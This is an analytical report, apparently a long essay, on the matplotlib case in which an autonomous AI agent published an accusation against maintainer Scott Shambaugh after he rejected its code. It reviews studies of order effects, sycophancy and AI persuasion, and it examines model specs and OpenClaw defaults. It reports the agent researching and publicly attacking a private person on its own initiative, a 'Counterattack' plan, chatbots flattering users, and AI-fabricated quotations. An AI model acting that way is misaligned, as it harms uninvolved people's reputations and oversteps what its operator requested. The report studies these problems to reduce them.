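Only the summary had more influence when participants read it first, which is a primacy effect. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants' opinions moved more towards the reviews. Participants rated the product after each piece of information, which usually gives later information more influence, so the primacy effect needs another explanation. Perhaps a summary seems redundant to someone who has just read some of the reviews, while reviews still add detail after a summary. Shambaugh's reply did not summarise the agent's post, so this difference between summaries and reviews need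 not apply to the two sides of a dispute.

Unfavourable summaries influenced ratings far more than favourable ones. When the summary came first, an unfavourable one lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a favourable one raised them by only about 0.3. Sellers' descriptions are usually positive, so the ratings may have had less room to rise than to fall. If the same applies to how readers judge people, a negative summary would do the most harm to someone readers had no reason to dislike.

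Many participants didn't realise how much the summary had influenced them. The summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%.

Product reviews are not disputes, and shoppers expect opinions to differ. The researchers also showed everyone the reviews, while many people who read a real summary stop there. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. A summary that mentions only the accusation could therefore leave readers with one side even if Shambaugh's reply is the first result below it.

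### When a language model reads both sides

A language model has to read the conflicting accounts to write such a summary. If the order of the documents changes the model's conclusion, everyone who reads the summary will be given a conclusion shaped by that order. Several researchers have tested models for order effects, and the results are as mixed as they are for people.

*On Psychology of AI* adapted Asch's experiment, which used lists of good and bad traits, to 200 pairs of job candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same six traits in a different order. When GPT-4o had to choose one for an interview, it picked the candidate whose good traits came first 65.5% of the time and the other candidate 31% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked each equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time, on the grounds that the candidates were identical.

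When the models rated the candidates separately, there was no longer a preference for the candidate whose good traits came first. GPT-4o gave both candidates the same score in 67.5% of pairs, and Claude did so in 77.5%. In the remaining pairs, all three models usually gave the higher score to the candidate whose good traits came last. GPT-4o therefore switched from primacy to recency because the researcher asked the question differently.

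Longer material has also produced recency effects. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the Polish criminal cases that Wojciechowski and colleagues had used with judges, lawyers and laypeople. Each model judged a case 720 times, rating guilt on the same ten-point scale. The table shows how much higher the average guilt rating was when the incriminating half of the case came last.

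| Who judged the case | One rating at the end | Another rating halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order than either GPT-4o or people. Instructions did not reliably reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but the same instruction made little difference to GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its judgment increased its order effect by 0.39 points. Neither model became reliably less sensitive to order when told to act as a legal expert.

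GPT-4o also gave higher guilt ratings when it had already rated the suspect halfway through, whichever half it read first, but people did not show this pattern. An AI system can therefore resemble people in one respect, such as recency, and still differ in how it reaches a judgment.

### Labels can matter more than position

Accounts of a dispute usually come with information about who wrote them. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026), Google's small open model Gemma 4-e4b read two short documents that recommended different answers, such as the project-management methods Agile and Waterfall. One document was an official guideline and the other was a more recent team update. Fitch tested 13 pairs of words, each in four versions.

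| Version | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall |
| 2 | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile |
| 3 | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile |
| 4 | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall |

For each version, Fitch measured e, the logarithm of the odds that the model would answer Waterfall and not Agile. Combining the four values separates the effect of the source from the effect of position:

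source effect = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

Waterfall comes from the update in versions 1 and 2, so the source effect is positive if the model favours the update. Waterfall comes last in versions 1 and 4, so the position effect is positive if the model favours the last document and negative if it favours the first. A general bias towards the word Waterfall would raise all four values equally, so it would cancel out of both formulas.

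In the cleanest test, the source effect was 1.05 and the position effect was −0.27. Moving an answer from the guideline to the update multiplied its odds against the alternative by about eight, while moving it from second place to first multiplied them by only about 1.7. The model favoured the first document in all ten formats that Fitch tried, but the strength of this preference varied about fivefold with the wording of the documents. The preference was generally stronger when the two documents differed only in their answer.

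These documents contained no arguments, and a one-word choice between planning methods differs greatly from a judgment about somebody's conduct. But the result suggests that a summary of the matplotlib dispute could depend more on how the sources are described than on which comes first. The model might give different weight to a post headed "The Scott Shambaugh Story" and a thread headed with the name of the software project before comparing their claims.

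### The first speaker in a group of models

Some AI systems combine several models that discuss a question before giving an answer. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested whether it matters which model goes first. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models took turns for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. The test covered 798 multiple-choice questions and ten pairings of models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, including GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash.

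The researchers compared each group's final answer with the answers the models had given alone. When the two sides had disagreed and the group chose one of their answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% of the time if that model spoke last. The groups also answered slightly more questions correctly when the stronger model spoke first (68.8% against 66.4%).

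The 21-point gap probably isn't due to order alone. When the stronger model spoke last, two copies of the weaker one had already answered, often with the same answer, so it faced a majority as well as speaking late. Speaking order also changed what the other models said, whereas reordering fixed documents in an experiment doesn't change their content. Xu, Hooi and Qiao cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models wrote their views independently, and the views placed later had more influence.

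When the stronger model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable restored part of its influence. Its share of the disagreements rose by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. This suggests it had sometimes switched from a correct answer to agree with the others.

Across these studies, language models have no consistent preference for the first account. GPT-4o, for example, showed both primacy and recency. Developers have also replaced many of these models, and order effects can change considerably from one generation to the next, as they did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

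### Chatbots that hear one party's story

People also ask chatbots to judge their own disputes, and the chatbot usually gets only their side. *ELEPHANT*, a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, partly on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models' replies protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human replies did. This was true even when the Reddit community had decided that the poster was at fault.

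The researchers also presented conflicts to the models from each party's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

Missing information can explain only part of this. Each party leaves out whatever the other would have mentioned, but the people on Reddit had read the same one-sided posts and often still blamed the narrator. The models also seem to have tended to agree with the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

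*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a later study by Cheng and other colleagues, found that people who discussed a conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better. A chatbot could in this way strengthen a first impression the user already had, much as reading further articles on the same side did in the health insurance experiment.

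This applies less directly when an outsider asks a chatbot about Shambaugh. The agent's post is a document, not the user's own story, so the chatbot can agree with the user without agreeing with the agent. But if the user has already read the post and asks why a maintainer discriminated against an AI, agreeing with the user means agreeing with the agent.

### Quotations that Shambaugh never gave

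An AI system can also add errors to an otherwise sympathetic account. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the matplotlib dispute that cited Shambaugh's blog but attributed made-up quotations to him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he was quoted in one of them as warning that it would become harder to tell human intent from machine output, and that volunteer communities would need new tools and norms. Shambaugh added a note to his blog saying that he had not spoken to Ars Technica and that the quotations were not his.

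Ars Technica removed the story later that day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, afterwards published a note in which he called the quotations a "serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story, took responsibility. He said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of Shambaugh's own words. He said that he and his co-author had written the rest of the article themselves.

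The false quotation that 404 Media reproduced was not hostile to Shambaugh and sounds like something he might have said, which made it harder for readers to notice that it was false. Anyone who started with the Ars Technica story was reading a professional news report, and most readers would trust its quotations more than an anonymous agent's accusations. Removing the story stopped new readers from seeing the error, but those who returned to the old link found a missing page with no explanation of the error.

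### Could an automated hiring check repeat the accusation?

In his first post, Shambaugh worried that an employer might one day ask ChatGPT to review his job application, and that ChatGPT might find the agent's post, sympathise with a fellow AI and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

Nobody seems to have tested this, and the existing experiments point to several possible outcomes. A system that found only the accusation would have the same problem as someone who had read only one side. One that found both accounts might favour either, depending on the model, the instructions and how each source was labelled. In the interview experiment, GPT-4o favoured different candidates when it compared them directly than when it scored them one at a time, so even the form of the employer's question can matter.

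The accusation could also have an advantage even if the hiring system has no bias toward other AIs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues, *Neural retrievers are biased towards LLM-generated content*, about the software that selects documents for a model to read. If this software ranked the agent's post higher because of how it was written, the hiring system might never receive Shambaugh's reply. But his account and the press coverage are now much easier to find than they were on the day of the accusation, and a system that retrieved them would have the context that an AI agent wrote the post after he rejected its code.

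An experiment could settle much of this for a particular model. Researchers could give it the same application with no information about the dispute, with the accusation alone, with the reply alone, and with both in each order, and then compare its recommendations. They would also have to let the model run its own searches, because a test that supplies both accounts can't show whether it would have found both.

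## What changes when the one-sided account is written by an AI agent?

An angry programmer could have written the AI agent's accusation against Shambaugh. People published accounts of their disputes long before AI agents existed, and those accounts left out the other side's facts just as the agent's did. But an agent could make matters worse by publishing sooner, needing less effort for each attack, writing more persuasively, or making it harder to find anyone responsible. Researchers have measured only some of these effects, and claims about the others are based on the matplotlib case or on argument.

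### Speed

AI writes faster than people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) timed both in online conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds on average to write a 54-word reply, while AI systems replied in less than a second and averaged 294 words.

An angry person can write a 1,100-word blog post in an afternoon, so an agent's writing speed alone gives it a fairly short lead. But a person also has to notice the rejection, look up the other party's history and find the time to write. Shambaugh argued that the agent's research and two long posts came too quickly for a person to have done the work by hand. His own account appeared a day later, and until then anyone searching for an explanation would have found mainly the agent's. He knew about the accusation because the agent had linked to it on the closed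 request. Otherwise, he might not have found out until someone else had read it.

*No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, argues that the whole sequence happened too fast for any human overseer to intervene. That goes too far, because the operator could have asked to see posts before the agent published them.

### Cost

The claim that AI agents reduce the effort needed to attack someone with a one-sided account is supported mostly by argument. Shambaugh wrote that one malicious person could previously ruin a few lives at a time, while one person with a hundred agents could affect thousands. He added that attacks like this had mostly been a problem for public figures, and that ordinary people could now expect them too.

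The matplotlib case supports part of this. An agent researched a private individual and published a long personal attack. This apparently took almost no human effort, although the evidence for that comes mainly from the operator. It also took no special skill. Shambaugh found no sign in the agent's personality file of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But the agent attacked only one person, and nobody has documented an operator doing this to hundreds of people or measured what each attack would cost.

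Even a hundred accusations won't change opinions unless people read them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The accusation against Shambaugh attracted attention partly because it was so unusual, and the hundredth post of this kind might attract none. It could still harm a target who has little else online under their name, because an employer who searches for that name may find it.

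### Persuasiveness

The evidence on persuasiveness is much stronger, because researchers have measured it in large experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI-generated content can influence people at least as effectively as non-experts can, and AI can match human experts at writing fixed text, such as an article. In one experiment it describes, people changed their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after interacting with AI, compared with 9 after interacting with other people.

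Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with stronger human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader added to people's agreement, compared with the control group, and how many more points AI added.

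| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had picked the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

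The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, and its effect then matched that of the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed people's opinions more. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could barely tell when a persuader was inaccurate, as the correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the other party had lied was only 0.05.

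If AI wins conversations by fitting in more claims, it should have a smaller advantage in a blog post, because a human blogger has time to make as many claims as they like. That fits the safety report's conclusion that AI can match experts at fixed text. Most angry bloggers are not experts, though, so an agent might still write a more convincing post than they would. If the agent also answered every sceptical comment under its post, the situation would be much closer to the experiment.

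Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Those people had no particular reason to return to the subject, but someone deciding whether to hire Shambaugh could read the accusation for the first time years later.

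Emotional writing by AI does not always persuade people. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read AI-written letters describing life in 2050. The letters increased their empathy for people living then, but made no detectable difference to their support for climate policies or their donations. Shambaugh thought the accusation against him worked partly because it was emotionally compelling. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this, although the parents probably had firmer opinions about climate policy than readers of the accusation had about a programmer they had never heard of.

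### Does it matter if readers know that an AI wrote it?

Readers of the accusation had good reason to think an AI had written it, because it complained about prejudice against AI agents. In experiments on public policy, labeling text as AI-written has made little difference, so suspecting an AI author may not have made readers trust the accusation much less.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the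 human one, a difference that could easily be chance, and there was almost no difference between the AI label and no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. But among older people, support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

Labelling a chatbot as AI also made little difference to how much it persuaded people in the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points when people talked to an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 when it was labelled as AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of people remembered the label afterwards. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did make it less persuasive. The agent had listed its "Counterattack" plan in its second post,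 so people who read only the accusation did not see this evidence of its intent.

These results apply only partly to an accusation against a private person. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people had strong opinions, and few readers had any opinion of Shambaugh either. But the study's messages were reasoned arguments from a supposed expert, while the agent wrote in the first person about being rejected. The researchers expect an AI label to matter more for personal, human-sounding messages. Readers also learn little about a policy from knowing that an AI wrote the message, but because the agent was a party to the dispute, readers who knew that an AI wrote the accusation also knew that the accuser had a stake in the outcome. That could make some readers suspicious and others sympathetic.

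Two other experiments used personal conflicts. In one, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. As the title indicates, warning labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. However, these users were being told that they were right, which is more welcome than hearing a stranger complain about another stranger.

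In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants judged how much a blaming or apologetic message showed about whether its sender was warm or cold. They judged messages with an AI label less informative. If that applies to public accusations, someone who lets an AI write one may lose less respect for its tone than someone who writes it themselves. But the experiment measured what people thought of the sender, not whether they believed the accusation.

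None of these experiments had an AI accuse a named private person and then measured what readers thought of that person. The best guess is that a well-written accusation by an AI is about as persuasive as one by a competent human writer, and that an AI label would do little to protect the target.

### Who is responsible for what an agent publishes?

Shambaugh couldn't name his accuser, a problem that people attacked anonymously online have always faced. But an anonymous person who writes an accusation has at least decided to write it. When an AI agent writes one, even finding its operator may not settle whether a human made that decision.

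It may also be unclear who could stop the agent. Shambaugh pointed out that no company controls OpenClaw agents, which run on free software on people's own computers. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

*No One to Blame* checks OpenClaw for 20 conditions that make it hard to hold anyone accountable for an AI system, and finds 17. One is that people shift blame onto the AI. The evidence for this in the matplotlib case includes Shambaugh's estimate that a quarter of comments sided with the agent. But these commenters may only have agreed that he had treated the agent's code unfairly, which doesn't show whom they would have held responsible for the post.

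Some sceptics think the operator was the real author. In a comment on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the case, Daniel Feenberg argued that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He added that AI can't take responsibility any more than a typewriter can, so the human should bear any blame. A reader called Évelyne, commenting on Shambaugh's fourth post, suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent. On this theory, the operator identified with the character, took the rejection personally, and used the agent to retaliate from a safe distance. Her evidence was that the accusation differed sharply in tone from the rest of the agent's blog.

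Évelyne's theory is possible but hard to test, because the operator has not published the agent's full logs. The change in tone is weak evidence, since a rejection could also have changed what a model wrote next. Feenberg is right that the prompt would help settle who chose the words, but his conclusion about blame doesn't depend on it. The operator gave the agent a public blog, told it to post often and answer critics without asking, and left it running for six days after the accusation. That makes the operator responsible for at least serious carelessness, even if the agent chose every word. The typewriter comparison works less well for authorship, because a typewriter doesn't look up somebody's work history and decide what to write about it.

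The agent's account also posted a comment against blaming the operator, which Shambaugh quoted. According to the comment, a boss can correct or dismiss a human subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. In fact, an operator can switch the agent off. By the comment's reasoning, a boss who objects only after the bad behaviour is also less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand, which seems backwards. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against reading much into it.

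Shambaugh did not think it mattered much whether a few people were directing many agents or many people were failing to supervise theirs. A reader called ag objected under his second post that this view lets people pass off deliberate abuse as a software error. That is a good objection when deciding how to punish an operator, because intent matters there. But either way, the target's immediate problem is having to answer the accusation without knowing who, if anyone, can take it down.

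### Are there other cases?

The matplotlib dispute remains the only easily found, well-documented case of an AI agent publicly accusing a named person. Nine months later, in November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon for examples of agents being used to harass and intimidate people, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. Matias expected such harassment, both deliberate and unintentional, to become more common.

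*Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses public posts to identify incidents in which AI systems seemingly schemed against people. Six of the posts were about the matplotlib dispute, and the paper counts them as one incident. Others described agents that had deleted people's data, which is harmful but doesn't involve a public accusation.

A comment under Shambaugh's fourth post may describe a similar case. A commenter called Miss Kitty wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had deleted a social media page as a result. Nobody seems to have verified this, and simpler software than an AI agent could have sent the insults.

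Chatbots have made damaging statements about people more often than AI agents have, but usually in answer to a question. After the journalist Kevin Roose wrote about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots being hostile about him. One wrote a long attack on his character that ended "I hate Kevin Roose", according to *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical paper on chatbots that spread negative claims about people. In July 2026, a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements its AI had allegedly made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In both cases, people could identify the company behind the chatbot.

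Such attacks may be more common than the known cases suggest. Shambaugh recognised his accuser as an AI and had the time and knowledge to investigate it. Other targets may have assumed that a person was attacking them, or never found the post. With so few known cases, any claim about how often agents do this, or how much harm they usually cause, is a guess.

### When does it pay to publish first?

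An agent's speed is most useful if the first account has an advantage over later ones. Economists have built two models of how people choose between competing explanations, and the models have opposite implications for whether going first helps.

In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) assume that a persuader can't invent data but can choose which facts to reveal. Their main example is an employee deciding whether to get an MBA. People with MBAs earn more, but in the example the degree itself doesn't raise their pay. Ability and social skills make people more likely both to get the degree and to earn well.

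1. A business school, which wants students, speaks first. It draws the employee's attention to one more fact about people, their years of experience.
2. The employee looks at the data. In general, experienced people are no more or less likely to have an MBA. But among people on the same salary, the two are related. Those with less experience tend to have more ability, which makes them likelier to have the degree.
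3. If the employee knows only about degrees, experience and pay, just one explanation fits this pattern, which is that degrees and experience both raise pay. Even a careful employee, who accepts an explanation only when the data rule out all the others, now believes something false.
4. The employer, who would have to pay for the degree, replies that able people both take MBAs and earn more. This is true, but it doesn't refute the school. Among equally able people, those with MBAs still earn more because of their social skills.
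5. The employee therefore keeps the school's explanation. To refute it, the employer has to reveal every common cause. There are two in this example, but in real life there could be dozens.

The order matters because the employer could have won easily by speaking first. Suppose a lottery gives some people scholarships, which make them more likely to take an MBA but don't affect their pay. By revealing only the lottery, the employer could convince the employee that high earners choose to take MBAs. This explanation is also false, but once the employee accepts it, the school can no longer use experience to argue that MBAs raise pay. Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that whoever speaks first is more likely to succeed, needs fewer facts, and may block the other side's best argument.

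In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume instead that people accept whichever explanation makes the known facts most likely. In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate (θ) equally likely and has two explanations to choose from.

- The entrepreneur has had the same chance of success throughout. The probability of this exact record is ∫(1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%, where θ runs from 0 to 1.
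- Something changed after the second failure, so the last three companies had a new success rate. The probability is ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%.

The record is five times as likely under the second explanation as under the first, so the investor accepts the second even if the first is true. The investor then ignores the two failures, which raises the forecast for the next company from 57% to 80%.

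A rival can then offer an explanation that fits even better, for example that this record was bound to happen however good the entrepreneur was. If the investor is willing to consider this explanation, they will prefer it because it makes the record 100% likely. But it also makes the record useless as evidence, so the forecast returns to 50%, where it was before the investor knew anything.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam analysed persuaders who compete at the same time and found that those with opposite aims cancel each other out. Burkovskaya and Starkov applied the model to persuaders who speak in turn and concluded that the last one has the advantage. This advantage is limited because nobody can improve on an explanation that already makes the facts certain.

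The models differ mainly on when people give up an explanation. In *Causal Persuasion*, people keep the first explanation they accept until new facts rule it out, whereas in *Using Models to Persuade*, they drop it as soon as they hear one that fits better.

Suppose a reader already believes that Shambaugh closed the request to protect his territory, then learns that he had reserved the task for beginners. This doesn't rule out the first explanation, since he could have had both motives. A reader who follows the first rule would keep blaming him. But the new explanation fits his detailed description of the task better, so a reader who follows the second rule would change sides. (The comparison is loose, because *Causal Persuasion* is about patterns in large amounts of data, not one person's motives.)

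Neither rule fits all the experiments. In the school experiment, the second article changed many minds without refuting the first, which fits the second rule better. The warehouse fire experiments also fit the second rule better, since people kept using a retracted cause until they learned of another. But the jurors who interpreted new evidence in favour of the side they thought was ahead behaved more as the first rule predicts. Both models assume that people read the evidence accurately, so neither can explain that distortion. They also leave out forgetting, which probably helped the later side in the vaporizer experiment.

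Above all, both models assume that the audience hears the second persuader. The biggest advantage of publishing first is that many readers may never read the reply. Publishing first can also help if readers take a public position or read more of the same side's material before they see the reply. If the same people read the reply a few days later, with nothing in between, the experiments suggest that publishing first is more likely to be a disadvantage.

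The account published first isn't always the one people read first. The agent published a day before Shambaugh, but the Hacker News discussion began from his post, and reporters interviewed him, so many people who heard about the dispute started with his side.

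## What could reduce the advantage of a one-sided account?

Publishing first helps a side most when readers never see the other side's reply, so measures that show readers the missing facts are the most likely to reduce this advantage. Other measures try to change how people read, what agents publish, or who is held responsible for it.

### Reminders that something is missing

Reminding people that information is missing can reduce the omission effect, even without supplying that information. Reminding them of the unseen arguments cut the bias by more than half among Brenner's participants, and reminding them of the hidden numbers cut it by about half among Enke's.

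Both reminders pointed to a specific gap. The Washington court's video warned about bias in general and didn't help jurors who had read news about the case. A question such as "What reason did the maintainer give?" would therefore probably help readers more than a label with general advice to consider other viewpoints.

But a reminder can't supply a fact that readers have no way of guessing, such as that the task was for beginners. At best, it makes them less sure or prompts them to look for more information. It would also make them less sure of accounts that leave out nothing important, including fair complaints.

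### Asking people to read before they share

In 2020, Twitter began asking users who were about to share an article whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the question, and that a third more people opened an article before sharing it. If one person in four would have opened the link anyway, as the Facebook data suggest, a rise of a third would make it one in three, and most people would still share the article unread.

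The prompt also leads people only to the linked page. If that page is the agent's accusation, more people will read 1,100 words of one party's case, and it may convince them more than the title would have. To counter steering, the prompt would have to offer the other side's page as well.

When Leung and Urminsky had people consider the opposite search, the gap in beliefs about caffeine shrank by about half.

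### Both accounts on one page

Showing both accounts together addresses the omission effect and makes it harder to steer readers, since they don't have to look for the second account. It doesn't remove order effects, because people still read one account before the other.

The benefit of printing both accounts side by side could be large, judging by the school experiment and the mock jurors who had read news favoring both sides. But in these experiments, researchers gave people the second text and expected them to read it. On a real page with two columns, some people will read only one.

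The table compares the measures using figures from the school experiment. It assumes that 88 of every 100 people side with the first account if they read only that one, and that 55 do if they read both. The other assumptions are invented.

| What happens | Readers out of 100 who side with the first account |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees the other side | 88 |
| One reader in ten follows a link to the other side | 85 |
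| A reminder halves the bias, and nobody reads further | 72 |
| Eight readers in ten read both accounts on one page | 62 |
| Everybody reads both accounts | 55 |

The reminder would probably help less than this result suggests, because the result is based on the assumption that casual readers would respond to a reminder as strongly as people in experiments did.

The figure of 55 is also not a target for every dispute. Gehlbach and colleagues wrote three arguments for each side of the school merger, so an even split was reasonable. Many real disputes are less balanced, and two columns of equal length can make a weak case look as strong as a good one, a problem called *false balance*. In the matplotlib case, the agent's guess that Shambaugh was insecure could get as much space as the label showing that the task was for beginners. A reader might then decide that the truth lay in between, although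 only one of the explanations had evidence behind it.

A page can reduce the advantage of a one-sided account by showing the evidence for each claim and making it clear when a claim has none. Somebody still has to choose the evidence, and readers may trust a platform's choice more than either party's.

### A reply attached to the accusation

A reply on the same page as the accusation addresses the omission effect for readers who arrive after the reply appears. Community Notes are the best-measured example, but they reduce a post's total reposts by only about 12% because they usually appear late.

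The reply needs to contain the missing fact, not just a link to it. Shambaugh expected people who searched for his name and found the accusation to be confused, but hoped they would ask him about it or click through to GitHub. That may be too hopeful, since few readers of debunked stories in 2016 also read the fact-check. A sentence saying that the project had reserved the task for beginners would reach people who never click.

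Attaching the full record has a similar weakness, because the GitHub thread lacks the accusation's simple story. Story order helped both sides in Pennington and Hastie's experiment, so a short account in that order would probably work better than the thread alone. It could link to the thread for readers who want to check the account.

### What AI developers ask of their models

A different approach is to stop agents from publishing such accounts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks rules by authority. *Root* rules apply whatever anyone tells the model, while *user-level* rules are defaults that users and developers can override by explicitly asking for something else.

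The rule closest to the matplotlib case is a user-level rule that bars gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity toward individuals, unless someone explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it. Under the root rules, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and may not act as an enforcer of laws or morality. In this version, models also had a root duty to limit side effects, prefer easily reversible steps, and disturb other people as little as possible.

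In an OpenAI example close to the agent's behaviour, a user is having difficulties with a peer. The model can suggest ways to handle the problem but must never contact the peer on its own initiative. OpenAI also lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors a model might make, and notes that social media may amplify it.

Under these rules, the agent should not have published its attack, because none of its operator's known instructions explicitly asked it to abuse anyone. It was allowed to write about the closed request, which was part of its work, but not to call Shambaugh insecure. An operator could lift the ban on abuse by asking for an attack, but the other rules would still apply.

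OpenAI is more permissive about one-sided persuasion. Its models must not write material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, and users can't override this. But the models should write a persuasive speech in favour of one candidate if a user asks for one aimed at a general audience. The agent's post was also for a general audience and wasn't about an election, so the ban on targeted manipulation would not have stopped it.

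OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar overall. One relevant change is that the duty to control side effects is now a user-level rule, which an operator can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted this change, but reported an assessment by the AI model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

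The new version also includes a passage about anger. The model can help a user reconsider an angry email that they might later regret sending. This could prevent some one-sided posts by people who use AI to write them. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because the angry words came from the model and not from a user it could calm down. The operator denied having read the accusation before it appeared.

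Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for Anthropic's models, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. But Anthropic accepts that clear rules make more sense in some circumstances, such as when mistakes would do serious harm, when a model's own judgment may be too unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Publishing an accusation against a named person arguably meets all three conditions, so there is a good case for a firm rule here even for a developer that usually prefers judgment. Such a post can damage someone's reputation for years, an agent that is a party to the dispute is a poor judge of it, and an operator with a grudge has a reason to provoke the agent into posting.

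Written rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully follow its rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules forbid. In the matplotlib case, the operator had switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which company's rules the accusation broke.

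### OpenClaw's default instructions

OpenClaw comes with default instructions in a text file, the *AGENTS.md template*. Agents may freely take any action that affects the outside world if the user asked for it, including sending messages, emails or posts on the user's behalf. They must ask before taking public actions that the user did not request.

An earlier wording, which some operators' copies still contain, required agents to ask before sending any email, tweet or public post, and before doing anything they were uncertain about. OpenClaw had adopted the looser wording by May 2026.

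The difference in wording matters in the matplotlib case, where the operator had asked for regular blog posts but not for this one. An agent could reasonably treat any blog post as requested by the user under the current wording, but the earlier wording would have required it to ask unless the operator had told it not to. "You respond, dont ask me" could well have counted as telling it not to ask.

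OpenClaw also has agents confirm irreversible actions that the user didn't ask for. The agent wanted its post to be "a permanent public record", so by its own description the post was irreversible. A clearer default would explicitly require an agent to always ask before publishing accusations against named people, even when it has general permission to blog.

An operator could remove such a default in seconds by deleting a line of text. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent's instructions are plain text files, which OpenClaw adds to the model's prompt every turn. Even if the line stays, the model may not follow it.

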